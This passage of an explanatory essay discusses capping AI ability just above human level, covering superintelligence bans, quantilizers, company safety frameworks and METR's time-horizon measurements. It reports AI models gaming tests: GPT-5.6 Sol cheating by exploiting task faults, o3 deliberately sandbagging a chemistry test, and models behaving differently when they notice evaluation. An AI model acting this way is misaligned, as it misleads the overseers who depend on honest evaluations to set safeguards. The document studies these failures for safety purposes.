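| Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus features such as a kill switch |
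| Above either computing limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Aguirre proposes a limit that would rule out some systems slightly better than the best humans and allow others. In Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, he defines "full AGI" as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He wants nobody to build full AGI for now, but he would allow many systems that beat everyone at one task. He counts these as "Tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use to extend their own abilities.

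Limits on computing power don't match that line very well. A narrow system can be far better than people and remain well below the limits. AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. A fixed limit would also loosen over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years the limit would allow systems that would once have needed eight times the permitted amount.

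The limit on running systems would restrict how many AI copies could work together. Holden Karnofsky's estimate in Cold Takes assumed that each human-level copy would need 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, 10^20 operations per second would support a million copies. That is far fewer than the 300 million in his estimate, but more than the number of people any company employs to do research.

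Aguirre acknowledges that autonomy, generality and intelligence are hard to separate, because improving one tends to improve the others. In particular, a very general and intelligent system may be easy to make autonomous.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The number of signatories later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

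The wording leaves it unclear whether the ban covers AI with only a small lead over humans, which a law would have to settle. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A system slightly better than everyone at 60% of tasks would meet that definition. But it would fall well short of the AI described in the statement's introduction, which would "significantly outperform all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks.

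The institute also commissioned a poll of Americans, in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% don't want a race to superintelligence. He appears to have counted everyone outside the 5%, though those people may have wanted many different things.

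### Can anyone enforce a ceiling?

Critics doubt that a ban on superintelligence would work. Mindplex Magazine's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that after a Western ban, research would move to less regulated countries and China would gain a monopoly. Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the related argument that superintelligence is a growing body of knowledge rather than a single product, so governments cannot outlaw it any more than they can outlaw mathematics.

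Supporters reply that governments can monitor chips and data centres even if they can't monitor ideas. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for checking that countries comply. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, ban large training runs and restrict some research. Countries that broke the treaty could face sanctions or even the destruction of their data centres. The speaker accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

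A ceiling just above human ability would be especially hard to enforce by testing, because a small lead is hard to confirm even in chess, and most work has no clear winner. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* denies that anyone can objectively measure intelligence and compare it between people and machines. Chess is an exception, since ratings predict who will win, but the objection is fair when applied to a law about "most cognitive tasks". The difficulty of testing is a good reason to limit computing power, which inspectors can count, even though it is a poor measure of ability.

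Governments can already restrict particular models. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* describes how the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which forced the company to disable it and the related Mythos. But controls on who may use a model don't stop anyone from training a better one.

### Lost benefits, and who controls what remains

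A ceiling would also rule out useful systems. Aguirre thinks people would lose little, because scientists with powerful tools could make most of the same discoveries more slowly. He also argues that waiting is safer, since people can build more capable systems later, when they know how to do it safely. But about 60 million people die each year, and a later cure won't help those who die of a disease that AI could have cured sooner. Aguirre accepts that slower medical progress is a real drawback. How much weight it deserves depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is without a ceiling.

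Another objection is that a ceiling gives great power to whoever has permission to go above it. Dean Ball, who argued against a ban in a debate with Tegmark (The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*), objects to building superintelligence through one central project. According to Marketing AI Institute, he thinks a government monopoly could be more dangerous than the current race between companies. *The perpetual technological cage* raises a similar worry that the owners of any superintelligence they can control might hold a permanent monopoly on power.

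A ceiling that applied to everyone could have the opposite effect. The leading company would have to stop at the ceiling, and its rivals could catch up and compete away its profits. The danger comes from exceptions, because a single government laboratory allowed to work above the ceiling would keep its lead for as long as the rule lasted. Goertzel's Nanny is the most extreme exception.

Aguirre expects AI to concentrate power even if it stays below the limits he proposes. His suggestions include AI that governments or non-profit organisations develop for the public, and a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends.

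### How a quantilizer works

A ceiling can also be part of how a system makes decisions. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. An ordinary optimiser looks for the action with the highest score, and that action may be an extreme one that its designers never considered. For example, a system that only tries to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. A quantilizer picks at random from actions that are good but not too unusual for a person:

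1. Start with a "base distribution", which gives the chance that a person would take each possible action.
2. Rank the actions by how well the system expects them to achieve its goal.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*, measured by how often people would take those actions.
4. Choose one at random, in proportion to how likely a person would be to take it.

With *q* at 1%, the system discards 99% of what people would do. The probabilities of the remaining actions add up to only 1%, so it multiplies each by 100 to bring the total to 100%. No action can therefore become more than 100 times as likely as it was for a person.

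Let *D(a)* be the chance that a person takes action *a*, *Q(a)* the chance that the quantilizer does, and *c(a)* the harm the action causes, which is never negative. Since *Q(a)* is at most *D(a)/q* for every action:

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm from a person. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful.

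Suppose a person doing a task is equally likely to choose any of a million plans, exactly one of which would cause a disaster. The person has a one-in-a-million chance of choosing that plan. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% keeps the 10,000 highest-ranked plans and picks one at random. Its chance of choosing the disastrous plan is therefore at most one in 10,000, and zero if that plan isn't in the top 1%.

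### What happens beyond the best human?

A quantilizer could be a natural way to build a weakly superhuman system. If its base distribution described the work of the world's best engineer, with *q* at 1% it would regularly produce work of a quality she reaches one time in a hundred. To do much better, it would need a smaller *q*, which would weaken the bound.

The table assumes that the quality of human plans follows a bell curve, that the system ranks them correctly, and that people cause a disaster one time in a million.

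| *q* | Average quality, in standard deviations above the human average | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001% | 4.9 | Certain |

Each tenfold cut in *q* makes the bound ten times worse but improves quality by less than the previous cut did. In the last row, the bound no longer rules anything out. Carey (2019) notes in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that as *q* approaches zero, a quantilizer becomes an optimiser that picks the best action a person might ever take.

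The bound limits a quantilizer's originality, and it would never take an action that no person would consider. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a one-in-10,000 chance of playing its Move 37. With *q* at 1%, a quantilizer using that estimate would play the move at most one time in 100, even if it correctly ranked the move as the best available. To play it every time, it would need a *q* of 0.01%, and a one-in-a-million disaster could then happen one time in 100.

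### Repeated decisions

The bound also weakens when a system performs many tasks. If each task has a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 10% over 1,000 independent tasks and 63% over 10,000. A person with the original one-in-a-million rate would have about a 1% chance over 10,000 tasks. A popular AI system could handle that many tasks in minutes.

Harm that builds up over several steps is a bigger problem. Suppose a disaster requires a particular unusual choice at each of three steps, and a person makes each choice one time in 1,000. A person would then make all three one time in a billion. A system that quantilizes each step separately at 1% could make each choice one time in ten and all three one time in 1,000, which is a million times the human rate. If the system chose a complete three-step plan at once, it would cause the disaster at most one time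 in 10 million, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length.

MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the method to sequences of decisions and gave an efficient algorithm for it. But the extension assumes that the harms of separate decisions don't depend on each other, so it doesn't cover cases like the three-step disaster.

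### Does it work in practice?

How reassuring the bound is depends on the human behaviour it is based on. A surgeon's risky operations harm some patients and save many more. A quantilizer that ranked operations by profit could choose many of the harmful ones and few of the ones that saved lives. The harm would stay within the bound, but the benefits that justified it might be lost. Carey shows that quantilizing offers the best guarantee when the system's score may leave out any amount of harm but only a limited amount of good. If the score can leave out unlimited amounts of both, only copying people offers any guarantee.

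Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a flawed score. In one, a simulated hopping robot was supposed to move forward but earned its score by leaning forward, so the ordinary optimiser learned to lean over and fall. In pinball, the optimiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it kept scoring without really playing. Quantilizers avoided the worst of these failures and did better than the optimiser in all three games.

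Quantilizers did less well against a system that just copied human players. With *q* at 1%, the quantilizer clearly beat the copier at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games. Pinball was the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. Too little data may be part of the difficulty. Carey had 3,835 human attempts at hopping, so the top 1% contained only about 38 examples to learn from. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.01% would need hundreds of thousands of attempts to have that many.

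Developers already use a similar method when they have a chatbot send the highest-scoring of several replies, as in the persuasion experiments. If a model would write a particular reply one time in 1,000, choosing among 12 replies can't raise that above 12 times in 1,000. This limits rare harms but not common faults, such as false claims. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that selecting more strongly for a high score may improve the true quality of replies up to a point and then make it worse, when the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

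### Limits on scope

Some researchers would let AI become far better than people, but only at separate tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each do a job such as translation or engineering design. AI could also develop new services, with people choosing the goals. No single agent would need to pursue its own aims across every area. Drexler gives translation as an example of a safe service that could become superintelligent. A translation system might need to know a great deal about the world but use that knowledge only to translate.

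Drexler expects that separate AI services could compete with and check each other, but he warns that people could use them to cause harm or build dangerous agents, and that some could be addictive. Separate services would not prevent gradual disempowerment, since a company can replace its staff with a hundred narrow systems just as it can with one general system. AI companies have also moved towards general agents, such as those that now do much of Anthropic's research.

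Yoshua Bengio, an AI pioneer, wants to keep AI's generality but remove its agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could also protect people from other AI systems by estimating the chance that an action they proposed would cause harm, and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

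A simple program could undo this limit by repeatedly asking the system which action would best achieve some goal and then taking that action. Aguirre suggests designing question-answering systems to avoid questions about what to do, but those are often the questions people most want answered. Even a system with no goals could have great influence, as in the earlier example of the manager with a slightly more accurate adviser.

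In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the prominent AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue for specialised systems, which they expect to perform better than general ones. They point out that a system with limited resources can do more on one task if it doesn't spread them over many. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best at every possible problem. But those problems include countless ones that nobody would want to solve, and useful tasks may have enough in common for one system to do many of them well.

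If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, a rule that kept systems narrow would sacrifice little, because companies would build narrow systems anyway. But their goal is a system that can quickly learn to exceed people at anything important. Such a system might do one job today and a different one next week, so its current specialisation would be a weak safeguard.

### Limits on influence

Commercial chatbots have already been more persuasive than champion debaters, so a ceiling on general ability would come too late to keep AI persuasion at human level. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its safety framework. It covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A model could be more persuasive than any human without reaching that threshold.

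In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would address persuasion through other measures, such as rules against using its products for political campaigning. Those rules restrict what customers do, but they don't require OpenAI to test each new model's ability to persuade, as tracking the risk would.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty. The Act would probably allow a chatbot that changed people's minds with accurate information, however persuasive it was. China's rules on human-like chatbots, which took effect in July 2026, deal more directly with emotional influence. A December 2025 draft of those rules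 barred companies from designing such chatbots to control users psychologically or make users addicted.

The EU and China also require companies to label some AI-generated content. Aguirre supports labels, as well as laws against AI impersonating people. Labels can stop someone from mistaking a machine for a person, but they didn't protect people from flattery in the sycophancy experiments.

AI was less persuasive when it had to write and reply at a human debater's pace, so a rule for campaign chatbots could also limit the length and speed of their messages without banning any opinion. These limits would annoy people who wanted a detailed answer, and a campaign could offset the limits by holding more conversations.

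Developers could also change what they reward AI systems for. Drexler argues that a system can give good advice without being trained to get its advice accepted. If an adviser is rewarded whenever the client does well, it benefits from pushing the client towards its favourite option. If it is scored only on how accurately it predicts the result of whatever the client chooses, it has less reason to push, though it might still favour options with predictable results. Drexler also warns that competition could favour systems with more appealing messages. Aguirre would therefore give AI assistants a legal duty to put their users' interests first, like a lawyer's duty to a client.

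Competitions reserved for people limit AI's influence by keeping some prizes and attention for humans. Chess tournaments ban players from using engines, which has helped human chess keep its audience. Officials can search players in a tournament hall, but they have more trouble detecting engine use by people playing at home. A literary prize for human authors would be similarly hard to police, because novelists usually work unsupervised.

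### Which company commitments are binding?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that describes dangerous abilities and the safeguards the company will use if a model develops those abilities. These frameworks don't set a general ceiling on ability. The companies wrote them voluntarily and can change them.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause is therefore least likely when the leading companies are closely matched, which is also when each has the most reason to hurry.

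Some commitments now have legal force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. A voluntary code that helps companies comply lists harmful manipulation among those risks. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

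## What happens to the safeguards if a system's ability is misjudged?

Many of the safeguards described so far work only up to some level of ability. Non-experts with an AI critic may be able to supervise a system slightly better than the best programmers, but not one that is far better. A ceiling just above human ability helps only if someone can tell when a system has passed it. If developers underestimate a system, they may rely on a safeguard that no longer works on it. If they overestimate it, they may withhold a useful system or trust it with work it can't do.

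### How METR measures ability

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known estimates of AI systems' time horizons. Its main figure is the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then try the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

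$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a four-hour horizon and a *β* of 1 would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the work takes people, and agents usually finish several times faster. It doesn't show that the model is better than the best people, because the professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers would be faster.

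### One model, three answers

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
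|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which could underestimate Sol, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with abilities it may not have. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

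METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable. It still had to judge how dangerous Sol was, and concluded from other test results OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI ability that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. The conclusion seems reasonable, but the long-term trend is little help in spotting a model that departs from it.

### Faulty tasks and noisy human times

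Cheating is only one source of error. In January, METR (2026) revised its collection of tasks, removing 15 and changing 53. Most of these had confusing descriptions, were easy to cheat on, or had scoring mistakes. METR also added 73 tasks, bringing the total to 228. After the revision, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

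The human times are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. METR measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In noisy data, the highest values tend to be too high, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than they look. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25–40%, though METR stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

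Statistical choices can matter just as much. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, and its estimates of recent models' time horizons fell by up to 20%. When it excluded public tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects instead that the model is good at the few optimisation problems among them.

METR also tried changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% success at a longer task length.

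*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking account of people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. But their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. But predicting when a safeguard will fail at a certain level of ability requires knowing the current level as well as the growth rate.

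### When the test runs out

Errors tend to be largest for the strongest models, because METR has few tasks hard enough for them. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and none was over 30. METR therefore calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

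METR has since added harder tasks, including much longer ones and more open-ended ones, in a November update described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

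Using people as the yardstick has a more basic problem that longer tasks don't solve. In a review of ways to measure AI agents, METR describes the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same money. Agents currently tend to do better on small budgets and people on large ones, so they are equal at some budget in between. Once an agent does better at every budget, there is no such point, and the horizon has no finite value. The measure could therefore stop working just as a system became slightly better than the best people.

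An alternative is to ask how much more a person would have to spend to get the same result. This still works when the agent is always ahead, but only if a person can eventually match the result. It might not help with the two AtCoder problems that only OpenAI's system solved.

### The same model with different software

Developers rarely use a model on its own. They run it with software that provides tools, stores notes and limits how long the model can keep trying. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, and much of it is choosing this software well.

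ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems on unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% with its standard software. The model scored 99.9% the same day with software that used OpenAI's features for managing information during long tasks. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair basis for comparing models. The higher score is more relevant to designing a safeguard, because users will choose whatever software works best.

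This is also a good indication of what tools added after testing could do. The model was identical in both runs, so the whole gain came from the software. A company could make such a change months after testing and releasing a model. Most software changes have smaller effects. When METR ran the same tasks on two testing systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on one and 164 on the other, while OpenAI's o3 did better on the system where Sonnet did worse. Much of that difference could be chance.

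The budget for a test also affects how capable a model appears. METR's review quotes AISI on a test that limited each model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Without that limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate their time horizons. The review also cites AlphaCode, an older programming system, which solved almost no problems on its first try but solved over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. A test with a small budget may therefore be a poor guide to what a rich company or government could do with the same model.

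### Models that hold back or notice the test

Sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, would also make a model look weaker than it is. In a 2025 experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI, o3 found a document saying that models scoring above 50% on a chemistry test would not be released. In some runs, it then gave wrong answers on purpose. Because the researchers had planted the document, the experiment shows that a model can sandbag but doesn't measure how often models do so in ordinary tests.

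Sandbagging is hard to identify from scores alone. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, notes that the newer models did slightly worse than earlier ones on some high-level biology tests. Sandbagging could explain the small drop, but so could chance or a side effect of training.

A model that notices it is being tested may still try its hardest, but it may also behave better than usual, which is the bigger concern. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra had. The newer model scored about the same on most alignment tests. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time, and argues that similar scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. Although this is an inference rather than a measurement, it is a reason not to treat an unchanged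 score as proof that nothing has changed.

METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had noticed it and told METR, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

Noise can make a system look either stronger or weaker than it is. But overly easy tests, poor elicitation and sandbagging all make it look weaker, so developers can't count on the errors to cancel out.

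### How much error can a small lead absorb?

Suppose a safeguard works on systems up to 200 Elo points ahead of the best people, and testers estimate that a new system is 100 points ahead. These numbers are invented, but they show how measurement error can matter. If errors follow a bell curve and the testers have no other information:

$$\text{chance over the limit} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{limit} - \text{estimate}}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

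The function Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors. With a standard error of 75, the limit is (200 − 100)/75, or 1.33, standard errors above the estimate. About 9% of the curve lies above that point, so the safeguard has about a 9% chance of not working on the system.

If the standard error is 150 points, the limit is only 0.67 standard errors above the estimate, and the chance that the system's true lead exceeds the limit is 25%. To bring that chance back down to 9%, the estimate must be 200 points (1.33 standard errors) below the limit. The developer could then use the safeguard only on systems with an estimated lead of zero or less.

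| Standard error | Chance that a system estimated at +100 is over the limit | Highest estimate that keeps the chance at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | +133 |
| 75 | 9% | +100 |
| 100 | 16% | +67 |
| 150 | 25% | 0 |
| 225 | 33% | −100 |

Doubling the error from 75 to 150 uses up the whole permitted lead. With an error of 225, even a system that seemed only as good as the best people would fail the test. Errors of this size would hardly matter for a system 1,000 points ahead, since it would be over the limit on any reasonable estimate. They matter most when the lead is small, because the error can then be larger than the lead.

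The formula doesn't account for hidden ability. If poor elicitation makes the system look 100 points weaker than it is, then a system that scores +100 most likely has a lead of 200. It then has a 50% chance of being over the limit, no matter how precise the test is.

### How fast a safety margin wears away

A safety margin is the distance between a system's measured ability and the level at which a safeguard is expected to fail. Even if the measurement is perfect, developers keep replacing their models with better ones. If time horizons double every *D* months, a margin lasts:

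$$\text{months} = D \times \log_2(\text{margin})$$

For example, suppose a safeguard works up to a horizon of 32 hours and today's model has a horizon of 16 hours, which is a twofold margin. If horizons double every four months, new models will reach the safeguard's limit in four months. With a fourfold margin, they would reach it in eight months.

METR's January estimates of the doubling time depend on which years it includes:

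| Models included | Doubling time | A twofold margin lasts | A fourfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 6 months | 13 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4 months | 9 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 3 months | 6 months |

The March correction lowered recent models' time horizons most, so the doubling time since 2024 was probably somewhat longer than 89 days. If AI itself speeds up AI development, every safety margin will disappear sooner.

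The formula can also express measurement errors in months of progress. The top of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the bottom, which is nearly 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than 18 months. METR says that its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so measurement error alone may use up a twofold margin by the day of the test.

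A METR evaluation also usually takes at least one or two weeks, and two weeks of progress at this rate is about 8%. The problem is bigger when nobody runs the test. METR's results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons, though METR warns against treating the page as a complete record.

Nobody has shown that safeguards fail at a particular time horizon. A model might become much better at long programming jobs without getting any better at fooling a judge, and then the safety margin for that judge wouldn't shrink. Ideally, a developer would measure the margin on the skill that could defeat the safeguard.

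### What overestimates cost

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that estimates from benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. From figures the companies released, he calculates that Google's agents complete 80% of real research tasks that take a person about 9 minutes, and OpenAI's complete the same share of tasks that take about 16 minutes. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

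Part of this gap comes from the choice of humans. METR's professionals were new to each task, and Naam says an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. The projections also came from a general index of AI ability rather than time-horizon tests of those models. Even a tenfold difference in human speed would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

A system's ability also varies by type of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents had a success rate of 79% at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. METR found that the longest tasks AI systems can reliably complete by using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter than the longest software tasks they can complete. A safeguard based on what a system does best could be far too strict if the system is only used for other work.

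A horizon also depends on how reliable the system has to be. OpenAI estimates that its agents complete 46% of tasks that would take people two to four hours. Agents with that success rate might reach 80% only on tasks that take people around 16 minutes. Under METR's formula, this would be roughly true of a model with a 50% horizon of three hours and a *β* of 0.57. An employer who needs dependable work should use the shorter figure. But someone using AI to attack computer systems may not need an 80% success rate if they can make many attempts, like a burglar who can try a hundred doors.

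Being too cautious has drawbacks. In the Elo example, suppose a system's true lead is 50 points, well below the limit of 200. With a standard error of 75, a developer who requires an estimate of 100 or less would wrongly reject the system 25% of the time. With a standard error of 150 and a requirement of zero or less, the developer would wrongly reject it 63% of the time. Patients might then wait longer for a useful medical system, or the developer might lose customers to a less careful competitor. After enough false alarms, staff may also stop taking warnings seriously.

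Overestimates can also cause harm more directly. A laboratory that overrates the AI systems it uses as researchers might let them choose safety projects without review, even though models have done badly at judging which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Wider margins and repeated tests

A safety margin protects against both noise and hidden ability if it is wider than the total error. Such a margin is easiest to keep when a system is far below the dangerous level. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 95% interval for the time horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, but METR could still judge the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. When a system is close to the dangerous level, a margin wide enough to cover the uncertainty might not allow the system to be any better than people.

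Repeated testing reduces noise, but each halving of the standard error takes about four times as many games. In a contest without draws, about six games against the best human would give a standard error of 150 Elo points, and about 23 would give 75.

Developers also have to count every test result. Suppose a system's true lead is 250 points, and it passes if its estimated lead is 100 or less. If the standard error is 75, the system has a 2% chance of passing one test. If the developer runs five tests and reports only the lowest estimate, the chance rises to 11%. If the developer averages all five, the chance is almost zero.

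Testers need to try different software, larger budgets and new tasks to find hidden ability, because repeating the same test won't reveal it. Very reliable systems require especially large tests to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, which is more than its whole January collection. METR (2026) already considered that collection nearly saturated in its February progress report, so testers need to replace tests regularly as well as repeat them.

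### Outside evaluators and staged release

Outside evaluators have less reason than a developer to accept a convenient score, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning and answered questions about risk. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

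METR had greater access to Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Anthropic then left out of the published report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers, so readers cannot check much of what METR found. An evaluator chosen and funded by a government, with a legal right to publish, would be more independent, though companies would still have good reasons to protect some details.

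Staged release means giving a system to a small group first and expanding access if nothing goes wrong. It can reveal abilities that testers missed, because users have their own tools and spend far longer with the system. It also limits how many people a mistake can affect.

Small groups may miss rare problems, though. To have a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous failure that happens once in 10,000 uses, a trial would need about 30,000 uses. Staged release also offers no protection while a developer is using a model internally, and it works only if the developer can withdraw access. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take back the copies.

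## What happens to the safeguards if a system improves itself unexpectedly?

The estimates of how long a safety margin lasts assumed that ability keeps doubling at a steady rate. That rate might increase if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors, because each new system would do that research better than the last and could produce its own successor sooner. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

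The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say it might not, because improvements may get harder to find, or research may have to wait for something AI can't supply. They ask under what conditions progress would keep speeding up even if a company's staff and computing power stopped growing.

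A system only about as good as a human researcher might be enough to speed up progress. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company could run many copies of it at high speed.

### How systems can outgrow their safeguards

A released system can become more capable without anyone training a new model. It may save notes and solutions for later use, or its users may connect it to new tools. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, described research he had worked on into improvements such as better prompts, tools and fine-tuning (extra training on a particular kind of task). A single improvement often helped in one area more than training with five times as much computing power would have, and sometimes more than training with twenty times as much.

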